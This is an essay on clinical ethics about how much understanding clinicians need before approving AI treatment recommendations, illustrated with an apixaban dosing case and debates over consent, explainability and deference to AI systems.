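# What clinicians must understand to approve AI treatment recommendations

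## What a clinician does when approving an AI recommendation

An AI treatment recommendation is a treatment, dose or management plan that an AI system proposes for a particular patient. Medical Protection, a doctors' defence organisation, notes that under most current frameworks for medical AI, a human clinician supervises these outputs, validates them and signs them off. Signing off, or approving, a recommendation means accepting it so that staff can carry it out. A clinician who rejects or changes a recommendation overrides it.

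Hospitals and regulators treat a clinician's sign-off as a safeguard. Whether it works depends on what the clinician understands when signing, and people disagree about how much is enough. It may be enough to know what the recommendation says, what the treatment does and how reliable the tool is. Or the clinician may also need to understand how the recommendation applies to this particular patient, and what follows from it.

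Predictive AI is already common in American hospitals. According to survey figures reported by the trade publication Healthcare Dive, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Recommending treatments is one of its less common uses. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2023, 92% used it to predict how inpatients would fare and 43% used it to recommend treatments, according to the US federal health technology office, ASTP (2025). The share using it to recommend treatments rose by 2 percentage points in 2024, which was not a statistically significant change. The survey covered machine learning and other predictive models, so it offers little evidence about the care plans that language models now draft.

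### The forms a recommendation takes

Recommendations differ in how much work they leave to the clinician. A risk score with advice leaves the most. For instance, the system estimates that an inpatient has a high chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and suggests early antibiotics. The clinician still has to decide whether the patient looks septic, choose the drug and write the order.

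A dose recommendation includes a drug, an amount and a schedule, so the clinician has one specific proposal to compare with the patient's record.

A drafted care plan is broader. It may cover drugs, tests, referrals and follow-up in a few paragraphs, and the clinician approves them all at once. The stakes can be high. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* describes how an AI output may influence whether a patient with gynecological cancer has surgery or chemotherapy first.

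A clinician has the least to do when the order is ready to be signed. The system has already filled in the drug, dose, route and frequency, and the clinician sends the order on with one click.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that the clinician's task of interpretation changes with the type of system. Clinicians also differ in how they view the output. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied clinicians using the AI Clinician, a system that predicts the effects of treatment strategies from past outcomes. It reports that those who found the system most useful saw its output as one more piece of evidence to consider alongside their own assessment. This is easier with a risk score than with a finished order, which combines the evidence and the decision.

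### From output to treatment

The sequence is much the same whatever form the recommendation takes. The AI system draws data from the electronic record, such as age, weight, laboratory results and current drugs, and computes an output. The record system displays this output, sometimes with a short rationale, and the clinician accepts, modifies or rejects it. If the clinician accepts it, it becomes an order, which in many hospitals a pharmacist checks before a nurse gives the drug. The pharmacist and the nurse may still catch a mistake, but they are working from an order that a clinician has already approved.

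A clinician approves the AI's recommendation before it becomes an order. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the common name for this arrangement, human-in-the-loop, and distinguishes it from arrangements in which the system acts first and staff review afterwards.

Designers can build help for the clinician into the approval step. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* proposes a medication workflow in which each recommendation comes with its reasoning, links to evidence and a summary of the rationale. If a recommendation needs further review before use, a warning prompts the clinician to recheck the data or look for missing information. However, the system can only warn about problems it detects, and it may miss a laboratory value that is six months out of date because the record looks complete.

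### Why hospitals rely on sign-off

The main argument for having clinicians approve AI recommendations is that the decision needs someone who knows the patient. A regulator can review a product once for a whole country, and a hospital can test it on its own population, but neither sees the individual case. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes how a large amount of governance therefore falls to the treating provider, "who presumably knows the patient".

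Omeljančiuk and colleagues give this division of labour a philosophical basis. They take from the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino three questions that clinical judgment must answer in turn: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI systems now help with the second by setting out treatment options. The third requires someone to combine the evidence with the patient's values and circumstances. They hold clinicians responsible both for what they know and for how they apply it to a specific patient. They also consider it a professional failure to reject a tool without justification when evidence shows that it reduces error.

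According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, and in some settings the law requires human oversight. This approach is meant to provide safety without delaying deployment.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to those same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. If that is right, the case for requiring a clinician's approval rests less on the clinician's superior reasoning than on the clinician having information about the patient that the system received late or not at all.

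### What a signature leaves open

A signature records that a clinician accepted the recommendation and when, but it looks the same whether they carefully reviewed the recommendation or didn't review it at all. A hospital can learn more from edits and overrides, which at least show that the clinician engaged with the output.

There is reason to suspect that the second is not rare. The US agency for healthcare quality research, AHRQ, describes a shift in the provider's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter". This assumes that people review machine output effectively and consistently, and AHRQ doubts that they always do. The best-known obstacle is automation bias. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, defines it as over-reliance on an AI's suggestion, in which the clinician accepts the suggestion without enough scrutiny, even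 against other evidence or their own judgment. AHRQ links it particularly to time pressure and high workload. A related problem, automation complacency, is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right, as reviewers may be less alert when errors are rare.

AHRQ draws these ideas from long-standing research on automation in general, and there is little direct evidence in some specialties. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* describes such evidence as scarce in gynaecological cancer care, but says oversight there must still be "active, not symbolic".

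The legal scholar Nicholson Price warns that rushed care leaves little room for the careful oversight that governance frameworks call for, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarised for a global health information network, that human review works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection, and may even add risk in places with very large patient loads.

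Incentives also favour accepting the AI's recommendation, so a clinician who understands the case well may still approve it. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting a justification, reassuring the patient and being liable if the tool is right.

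Understanding is only one of the things a useful approval needs. In a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, Davy van de Sande and two co-authors list four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital could provide the last three and still have clinicians approving recommendations they have not understood.

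### Thin and thick understanding

The distinction between thin and thick understanding comes from the ethics of patient consent. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* (Clarke, Oakley and colleagues, 2024) sketches two views of what a patient must understand for consent to be valid. On the thin view, the patient must understand certain separate propositions, such as that an operation will require a general anaesthetic, and the relevant statistics, but need not appreciate that the statistics apply to their own case. On the thicker view, the patient must also appreciate that the statistics apply to them, and must reason from the information in a way that meets basic standards of rationality.

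A hypothetical patient from the work of Savulescu and Momeyer illustrates the gap between the thin and thicker views. The patient correctly believes that anaesthesia carries a risk of death and that the operation requires an anaesthetic, but then concludes, "if I have this operation, I will probably die," which does not follow. The patient passes on the thin view because the initial beliefs are true, but the faulty inference means failing on the thicker one.

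Clarke and colleagues distinguish thin from thick understanding in patients who decide for themselves. A clinician approves a recommendation on someone else's behalf, so the distinction needs some adaptation. A clinician with a thin understanding of an AI treatment recommendation knows which treatment is recommended, what it does, its general risks and the tool's reported accuracy. A clinician with a thick understanding also knows how the recommendation applies to this patient and can reason from it, for example to say what would change it.

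A clinician can make a mistake much like the anaesthetic patient's, reasoning that because the tool's doses are right for nearly everyone, the dose it recommends is right for this patient. This is a reasonable bet when the clinician knows nothing else, but it fails once the record contains a fact that makes this patient different from most.

Thick understanding does not require knowing everything about the patient. In *What Understanding Is For*, Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) borrow from reading research the idea that understanding something means building a "situation model" that combines knowledge, purpose and context. The model need only be adequate for its aim. At sign-off, the aim is to decide whether this treatment should go ahead for this person, so the facts that matter are those that could change the decision.

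### Understanding of the model is a separate matter

Many medical AI systems are "black boxes," meaning that clinicians cannot see how the system computes its output. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra attributes this to scale, since a deep-learning model may track anything from hundreds to trillions of variables, and a human mind cannot follow that many or their interactions. Explanation tools only partly solve this problem. Some of the most widely used rely on a second, simpler model that approximates the first, so their explanations are best guesses at the original model's logic.

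Whether clinicians need such explanations is contested. Mishra argues that they do not. Opponents of a requirement often point to ordinary medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the argument that informed consent never required understanding an intervention's mechanism, only its risks and benefits. The opposing argument is that respect for patients includes being able to tell them how the doctor arrived at a diagnosis or treatment. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) follows the philosopher Alex John London in comparing AI with drugs, which doctors sometimes prescribe without knowing how they work. Users should know that the output can be mistaken and, ideally, in which kinds of cases mistakes are more likely. This knowledge of the tool's performance is part of thin understanding.

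*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* also warns about systems that display a chain of thought, a step-by-step rationale in ordinary language. Clinicians who mistake this text for the system's real reasons may wrongly believe they understand the tool, and the text may distract them from the evidence about the patient.

### An example: the dose of apixaban

Suppose an 82-year-old who weighs 71 kg has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. Apixaban lowers that risk by making blood less likely to clot. The patient's serum creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, has risen from 1.1 mg/dL six months ago to 1.7 today, which suggests that the kidneys are working less well. The AI system uses the older value and recommends 5 mg of apixaban twice daily.

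The US label (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised April 2025) gives a dose of 5 mg twice daily for most patients with this condition and 2.5 mg twice daily for those who meet at least two of three criteria.

| Label criterion | With the value the AI read | With today's value |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 82: met | 82: met |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 71 kg: not met | 71 kg: not met |
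| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.1: not met | 1.7: met |
| Dose on the label | 5 mg twice daily | 2.5 mg twice daily |

A clinician with limited understanding knows that apixaban prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding, that 5 mg twice daily is the standard dose, and that the tool has a good record. None of these facts is a reason to object to the recommendation. If the screen also shows the AI's rationale, with one of three criteria met, its arithmetic is correct for the numbers it uses.

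A clinician with thick understanding sees that this patient already meets one criterion for the lower dose, age, so the dose depends on weight and kidney function. The patient's weight is well above the threshold. Creatinine can change within days, so the clinician checks the date of the value and finds a newer result of 1.7. The clinician changes the dose to 2.5 mg, and probably also wants to know why the creatinine rose and whether it will stay up. If it settled below 1.5, the label dose would return to 5 mg.

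The same understanding affects later decisions. Suppose a colleague wants to add ketoconazole, an antifungal drug that raises apixaban levels. According to the label, a patient on 5 mg of apixaban should have the dose halved, but a patient already on 2.5 mg should not take the two drugs together. A clinician who had left the wrong dose in place would therefore also follow the wrong instruction.

None of this requires understanding the model. An engineer who could trace every step of the computation would find no error in it, because the problem is an outdated input. Thick understanding doesn't guarantee a good decision either. A clinician who sees the 1.7, knows the rule and still accepts the recommendation is showing automation bias.

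The 5 mg recommendation is a patient-specific error, because the dose would suit many patients but is wrong for this one. If the AI had recommended 10 mg twice daily as a long-term dose for atrial fibrillation, that would be a general error, which a clinician can recognise from the output and ordinary medical knowledge without the patient's details. In adults, the label's 10 mg dose is a starting dose for the first seven days of treating clots in the deep veins or lungs. No patient with atrial fibrillation should take it indefinitely, whatever their creatinine, so a thin understanding is enough to reject the recommendation.

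General caution does not solve the harder case. A clinician who distrusted the tool and cut the dose for every patient over 80 would get that case right, but would underdose others of the same age whose weight and creatinine did not meet the label's thresholds for a lower dose. Each underdose would be a wrong override, the rejection of a correct recommendation, and would leave the patient less protected against stroke than on the label dose.

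## Deciding whether approval requires thin or thick understanding

How much a clinician must understand depends on what the hospital wants approval to achieve. Approval has at least four purposes: to catch errors, fit care to the patient, make someone responsible for the decision, and ensure that someone can explain it to the patient. Thin understanding is enough for some of these purposes, but not all.

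### What each purpose needs

As the apixaban example showed, clinicians can catch general errors with thin understanding but need thick understanding to catch patient-specific ones. If a hospital's pharmacists and dose-checking software already stop most general errors, the clinician mainly needs to catch patient-specific ones.

Fitting care to the patient requires thick understanding, almost by definition. A clinician may know that a treatment helps most people and still not know whether a particular patient would accept its side effects or could get to the hospital for the necessary monitoring.

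It is harder to say how much understanding responsibility requires. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article on the ethics of clinical decision aids, uses the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between being accountable, which means facing sanctions when things go wrong, and being answerable, which means being able to respond to reasons. The article applies this distinction to patients, but it fits clinicians too. A clinician who signs without reading is still accountable, because a hospital can hold them liable for the signature whatever they understood. To be answerable, the clinician needs reasons to offer. Thin understanding can supply a reason such as "the tool is accurate and I saw no cause to doubt it", but that would not satisfy a family asking why nobody noticed the new creatinine result.

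How much a clinician must understand to explain a decision also depends on what the patient asks. Thin understanding is enough to answer questions about the treatment in general and the tool's record, but patients often want to know why they should have this treatment rather than another. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts first among treatments for a woman with breast cancer. The clinician can tell her the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why this operation is likely to do better than the alternatives. Few patients could make such a decision based on the accuracy figure alone.

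### The case for thin understanding

The case for thin understanding starts from Alex John London's comparison of AI with drugs. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote his examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Clinicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Other writers add penicillin, acetaminophen and electroconvulsive therapy. Clinicians were entitled to use these treatments because trials or long experience had shown they worked.

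Holm calls the matching position on AI the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using a black-box system's output if developers have validated the system to the standards that apply to drugs and devices. The rival Explanation View holds that the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the Validation View a philosophical basis they call computational reliabilism, on which people have good reason to trust a reliable algorithm's results even if they cannot see inside it. One recurring worry among critics, according to Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers*, is that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

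A doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works still checks the patient's kidney function and measures the level of the drug in the blood, because these determine whether lithium is safe for this person. The doctor needs to know how the drug applies to the patient, even without knowing its mechanism. The comparison with drugs therefore shows only that clinicians can manage without understanding the model, which is compatible with requiring thick understanding of the recommendation.

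The argument for thin understanding therefore needs a further step. A plausible one is that a doctor has to match a drug to the patient, whereas an AI treatment recommendation already takes into account the patient's age, weight and laboratory results. If validation shows that the system does this matching better than clinicians do, a clinician who repeats it may add more mistakes than they remove.

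In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise what they call the deference approach. They quote Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who meets her obligations as a knower will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system, but who also worry that this would violate patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens take a milder position. They think deferring looks reasonable when developers have trained and validated an algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

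Deferring to an AI tool can lead to fewer mistakes than reviewing its recommendations, even when the reviewer catches most of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. A clinician catches 40 of the 50 errors but also overrides 5% of the correct recommendations. That adds about 48 new mistakes to the 10 the clinician missed, so patients face about 58 mistakes instead of 50. This count doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, and one missed overdose may matter more than several needless changes. Even so, a clinician's ability to catch errors does not by itself justify the review. Experiments can measure how often clinicians catch errors and how often they reject good advice.

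The remaining arguments for thin understanding concern the accuracy that may be lost by requiring explainability. London (2019) weighs the two in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Hatherley and colleagues quote his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance of some offsetting benefit, is "a lethal prejudice". The public may agree with him. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

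Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate output helps a patient only if people interpret it correctly and act on it. A slightly less accurate system that clinicians understand and use well could leave patients better off than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread, in which case preferring accuracy would lead to avoidable deaths.

This dispute is about which model to buy. Thick understanding does not require a simpler model, so it does not reduce accuracy, but it takes more of the clinician's time. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) favour careful scrutiny of AI advice but accept that it can take too long in emergencies. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived cut the odds of surviving to hospital discharge by 12%. In such cases a hospital may reasonably accept thin understanding at the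 bedside and do the harder thinking beforehand, when it decides which recommendations staff may follow at once.

### How much a consenting patient must understand

Medical ethicists have long argued about how much patients and research participants must understand to give valid consent. On what Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, call the standard view, they must understand everything that the doctor or researcher has a duty to tell them. This view appears in the Declaration of Helsinki and other major codes of research ethics.

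Patients often consent without the understanding that the standard view requires. Millum and Bromwich cite a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment in their trial had been proven the best for their type of cancer and another 40% were unsure. If the standard view is right, many of these patients did not validly consent.

Millum and Bromwich reject the standard view with a pair of cases. A drug has risks A, B, C and D. One researcher knows only about A and B, discloses both, and warns that there may be unknown risks. Another researcher also knows about C but gives the same disclosure and warning. The two participants hear and understand the same things, yet only the consent given to the first researcher seems valid.

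There is no difference in understanding to explain this. Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure mainly serves to stop one person from controlling another's decision by withholding information. Understanding has a separate and smaller role. People must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to, but they do not need to understand the risks.

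Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, illustrate this with Dawn, who joins an asthma study. She glances at the consent form, gets bored within two minutes and goes back to watching television. When she meets the researcher, she says it all seems straightforward and signs. Her consent may be valid because she had a fair opportunity to learn what the form contained.

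In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty thinks this asks too little. In one of his cases, a refugee is trapped in a shelter partly destroyed by mortar fire. A medic could pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would allow a safe rescue, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter would collapse first and kill the refugee. The medic could also prop up the structure, which would crush the refugee's foot. Because they share no language, the medic uses gestures and conveys only the option of moving. The refugee gives a thumbs-up.

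The medic has withheld nothing and has explained as much as anyone could, and the refugee knows what the medic proposes to do, so all of Millum and Bromwich's conditions seem to hold. But Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up cannot justify the move, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. Consent has to protect people as well as let them deal with one another, and it can protect them only if they are in a good enough position to choose. The medic should instead do whatever is in the refugee's best interests.

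In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer object that the traditional model does not give investigators, who rely on consent, fair notice of when it is valid. They also object that the model could push investigators' duty to make sure participants understand past reasonable limits. Their alternative does not require comprehension for valid consent, according to PRIMR, a research ethics organisation.

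The table sets out the four positions and what each would ask of a clinician if approving a recommendation were like consenting to it.

| Position | What the patient must understand | What it would ask of the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Everything the other party must disclose | Everything the hospital and vendor must disclose about the treatment and tool |
| Millum and Bromwich | That this is consent, how to refuse, and what will happen | Which order the signature releases, and how to reject it |
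| Dougherty | Also the risks and the alternatives | Also the risks and the alternatives |
| Miller and Wertheimer | No fixed requirement to comprehend | No fixed requirement, if the process is fair |

### Why approval is different from consent

Taken literally, the parallel would mean that a clinician could meet Millum and Bromwich's standard and approve apixaban without knowing that it causes bleeding. That clinician would lack even thin understanding, and hardly anyone would call such an approval a safeguard.

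Clinician approval differs from patient consent because patients consent to what happens to their own bodies. Dawn may skip reading the form because she is giving up her own right and bears most of the risk. A clinician who skips reading the record puts the patient at risk, and has no similar right to be careless.

Approval also differs from consent in that it gives an assurance rather than permission. Millum and Bromwich work out what a patient must understand by asking what consenting consists of, and the same method works for sign-off. If a clinician's signature means "this dose is right for this patient", the clinician needs grounds for believing that about this particular patient. If it means only "I know of no reason to doubt the tool", thin understanding may be enough. Hospitals seldom benefit from leaving the meaning of a signature vague, so one that wants the stronger assurance should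 tell its clinicians that their signature gives it.

If patients can validly consent without understanding the risks, it also becomes more important that the clinician understands them. Millum and Bromwich argue that doctors must disclose information that they know, have reason to think is relevant to the patient's decision, and judge that the patient would expect to hear. A clinician who has not considered how a treatment would affect this particular patient has little such information to disclose, yet the patient's consent could still be valid.

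One part of the consent debate does apply well here. Suppose a vendor knows that its dosing tool performs badly in people with kidney disease and doesn't tell the hospital. Clinicians who approve the tool's recommendations are in the same position as the participant who never heard about risk C. Their approval is defective no matter how carefully they read the record, and the vendor bears most of the fault.

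### Accuracy on average and accuracy for one patient

The argument for thick understanding begins with a limit on what validation can show. Pozzi and colleagues describe an invented but realistic case, drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the smaller arteries of the lung.

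In a hypothetical case, Dr Parker's patient has a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, and doctors usually treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting. Small clots may not need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician. An AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulant because similar patients did best on it. Dr Parker prefers close monitoring without drugs. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with anticoagulants and a fear of bleeding.

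The system's good record does not settle this disagreement, because Parker has evidence that the system lacks. Suppose again that a tool is right for 950 patients in 1,000, and that 40 of its 50 errors fall on the 40 patients whose kidney function has changed since the last result it read. It is always wrong for those 40 and right 99% of the time for the other 960. The 95% figure is a sensible guide only until the clinician looks up the latest result and learns which group the patient belongs to.

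Supporters of thin understanding can reply that hospitals should give the system the missing facts. This is often the best remedy, and a system that read the new creatinine would not have made the apixaban mistake. But some facts enter the record only because a clinician thought to ask about them, as with the fear of bleeding in Parker's patient. To decide what to ask, clinicians need some understanding of what the recommendation depends on.

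They can also reply that clinicians overrate their ability to spot exceptions. Here the two sides disagree about something measurable. Thick understanding is worth requiring if it helps clinicians override the tool for the 40 and leave the other 960 mostly alone. If it only makes them more willing to override, deference is the better policy. Pozzi and colleagues add that researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs. This objection is weaker than the one about missing evidence, because it loses force as systems improve, while missing evidence would be a problem even for a very accurate system.

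### Treatment recommendations contain value choices

A diagnosis is right or wrong, at least in principle, but a treatment recommendation also reflects a view about which outcomes matter most. Pozzi and colleagues observe that Parker's advice and the AI system's are both meant to avoid risk, but Parker's guards against bleeding and the system's guards against the clot. More data about clots would not determine which of these the patient should fear more.

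Holm makes a similar point about medical reasoning, where the goal is to find the best option for a particular patient, whom he calls Hannah. Some of the premises come from statistics, but others come from her values. She may have religious reasons to rule out a treatment, or a treatment may stop her from doing something that makes her life worth living. An AI output therefore cannot determine the decision on its own, however accurate it is.

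Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, defend this position. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and electronic records. But they think managing a patient's care is different because it means choosing which risks that patient should take. Clinical trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients often have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. They argue that good medicine often departs from the technically correct answer, and that someone has to be accountable when it does.

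If approval required only thin understanding, the clinician could still ask patients about their values and pass the answers to the system, or the system could ask them directly. This would help when the values are easy to state in advance, but many are not. Parker's patient might never list "avoid bleeding" as a goal, yet the worry about bleeding matters especially because of the earlier bleed and the weak case for treating such a small clot. Thick understanding consists of connecting these facts. If software connected them, the clinician would still need to follow the connections to vouch for the result.

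### Disagreeing with an opaque system

Clinicians who have thought about the patient will sometimes disagree with the AI. Lim and colleagues describe a doctor who favours treatment X, then consults a black-box system that has a better record than human practitioners and recommends Y. She cannot find out why. She can keep to X, knowing that its expected outcome is worse, or switch to Y and abandon her own judgment without learning what was wrong with it. She may also be tempted to invent a rationale for Y, which would deceive both herself and the patient.

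They draw on Kempt and Nagel, who argue that a disagreement with a system that offers no reasons is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". Two doctors who disagree can compare reasons, and one may discover an oversight, but a clinician who disagrees with an opaque system can only choose between its recommendation and their own.

Lim and colleagues partly present the doctor's dilemma as a threat to her integrity. This seems the weaker part of their argument, since most patients would rather get the right treatment, even if their doctor is uneasy about it. The practical problem is more serious, because a doctor who cannot see why the system recommends Y cannot tell whether the recommendation is based on something she missed or fails to account for something she noticed.

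When the system does give reasons, she can find out. In another of their cases, the system bases its advice partly on the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain disease, and changes her mind. If the link had been spurious, she could have rejected the advice just as confidently. They call this process critical engagement. They treat transparency as one benefit to weigh against others, such as greater accuracy, and don't claim that it is necessary for using medical AI or that hospitals should always prefer it.

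Even an AI's real reasons for a recommendation may not help a doctor judge it. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a system that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy to a man called Hal, largely because he likes badminton. Lim and colleagues suggest that badminton may be a proxy for an active life, so the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. That conversation might be good, but it gives the doctor little reason to think that palliative care is right.

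Kempt and Nagel propose that a second physician give an opinion when an autonomous AI system contradicts the diagnosis of the physician in charge. Pozzi and colleagues see two problems with extending this rule to treatment. Treatment for an embolism cannot wait long, and the second physician may suggest yet another option.

They also point out that the rule places no requirement on a clinician who agrees with the AI. The clinician and the AI can both be wrong, perhaps for different reasons, and their agreement then strengthens a mistaken belief, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call false confirmation. A hospital that closely reviews only overrides can therefore miss clinicians with thin understanding, because they will tend to agree with the tool.

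Defenders of deference can fairly answer much of this by saying that medicine cannot wait until every disagreement is resolved, and that siding with the more reliable party is a sound policy. Pozzi and colleagues agree that not every disagreement needs resolving, but they want clinicians to make use of disagreements, for instance by repeating a test, looking for more evidence or changing a dose. Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulant, which neither she nor the system first proposed. But she can only find that compromise if she understands how each option would affect this patient.

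### Reasoning with the patient and answering for the decision

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should help interpret AI outputs. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, it describes them as "fellow workers" in reasoning who do more than state preferences. Patients don't need medical expertise for this. They can ask questions and report what they know about themselves, and the doctor then has to put reasons into words.

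The article proposes this as a possible remedy for automation bias. Warning doctors about the bias has had little success, and so have attempts to make users more accountable. But other research on accountability has found that people reason more carefully when they know they must justify themselves but don't know what kinds of reasons they will need. A patient's questions could have that effect on doctors. The idea is plausible, but it is based on evidence from other settings, and the article reports no trial of it.

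Patients can also correct the system. Some American programmes predict a patient's risk of misusing opioids, and a wrong prediction can lead a doctor to deny someone pain relief they need. A doctor who treats the patient as a source of knowledge has a reason to question the prediction.

One objection to co-reasoning is that busy doctors and very ill patients cannot reason together about every recommendation. According to the article, co-reasoning has to fit alongside other demands such as efficiency, and hospitals will need to adapt it to each setting. This leaves the requirement rather loose, but it gives hospitals a simple way to picture thick understanding, as the ability to answer a patient who asks, "Why this, for me?"

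Parsons and Rodman connect understanding to responsibility more directly. They say the clinician's lasting role is to own the risk of a decision made under uncertainty and answer for it. UVA Research News quotes them as saying that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. A doctor who will see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

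An AI treatment recommendation proposes what to do, whereas a laboratory result is one input to a decision the doctor still makes. This difference weakens one argument for thin understanding, that a clinician can own the decision to rely on a good tool, as doctors do with laboratory machines without anyone thinking them irresponsible. Lim and colleagues allow that "the AI model said so" may sometimes be an adequate account of a decision. But if the clinician doesn't reason about the recommendation, it may reach the patient without anyone having reasoned about it.

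### Thick understanding without understanding the model

These arguments suggest a middle position, that clinicians should have a thick understanding of the recommendation but need not understand the model. The apixaban example fits this position well.

The distinction between explanation and justification supports this position. An explanation gives the actual cause of a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it. Lim and colleagues show how the two can differ with the example of a man who dislikes a colleague and therefore reports him for stealing office supplies. The theft justifies the report, even though dislike caused it. A clinician who approves a dose needs the justification. London quotes the computer scientist Swartout, who says that justifying an expert system's actions means showing that they are reasonable by the principles of the field. London notes that either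 the system or the expert who relies on it can do this.

The middle position works best when there is a known medical rule or causal explanation and the clinician can see which facts the system used. It is harder to apply when either is missing.

Sometimes the system finds a pattern that isn't in any textbook. A clinician who then looks for reasons to support the recommendation may be making them up. Lim and colleagues warn that even careful and honest doctors can rationalise when they supply their own justifications for black-box outputs. They compare software that writes justifications for another system's outputs to a skilled rhetorician who can defend any conclusion. A persuasive case for one treatment gives the clinician very little evidence if a persuasive case could also have been made for the other.

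The clinician may also be unable to tell what the system has already taken into account. Parker worries about her patient's earlier bleed. If the system's advice already reflects the bleed, objecting on that ground would count it twice, but if it doesn't, deferring would ignore it. Pozzi and colleagues note that the problem grows as systems draw on more kinds of evidence, because it becomes harder to know how much weight each factor received.

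This affects the definition of thick understanding, which includes being able to say what would change the recommendation. That can mean what would change the right treatment, which a clinician can know from medicine alone, or what would change the system's output, which requires some information about the system. For apixaban, a list of the inputs and their dates would be enough, but Parker would also need to know how much a history of bleeding shifts the advice.

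*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a black box can still improve clinicians' working understanding of it, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Holm compares these explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still explains a good deal. Hatherley and colleagues are less hopeful. They point out that if a tool highlighted the parts of a breast scan that most influenced a high-risk classification, a physician who disagreed with the classification would still have little reason to accept it. Holm describes the risk that clinicians will assume the system detected in the highlighted area whatever they see there. Trials have tested whether explanations help in practice.

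For most recommendations, a hospital can ask clinicians for thick understanding and leave understanding of the model to its engineers, provided that the screen shows which facts the system used. When clinicians cannot justify a recommendation from medical knowledge, the hospital must require some explanation of the system, treat the output as one piece of evidence among several, or openly allow clinicians to defer to the system on the basis of its validation. The last option may be reasonable for a very well-tested tool, but the clinician's signature then adds little protection against patient-specific errors.

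### What clinicians say they want to know

Research with clinicians gives some support to both sides. According to Holm, Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians want an explanation of an output so they can justify decisions that rely on it. Lim and colleagues report that emergency practitioners told Townsend and colleagues much the same. One wanted to know why the system had made a diagnosis so they could decide whether to investigate further. A list of the findings behind the diagnosis might have been enough for that decision, even though the question sounds like a request to understand the model.

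Some other groups care less about transparency. Emergency radiologists valued it in one study, but emergency clinicians in another raised fewer concerns about it, and pathologists in a third thought it less important. Lim and colleagues conclude that more research is needed on what practitioners think and why.

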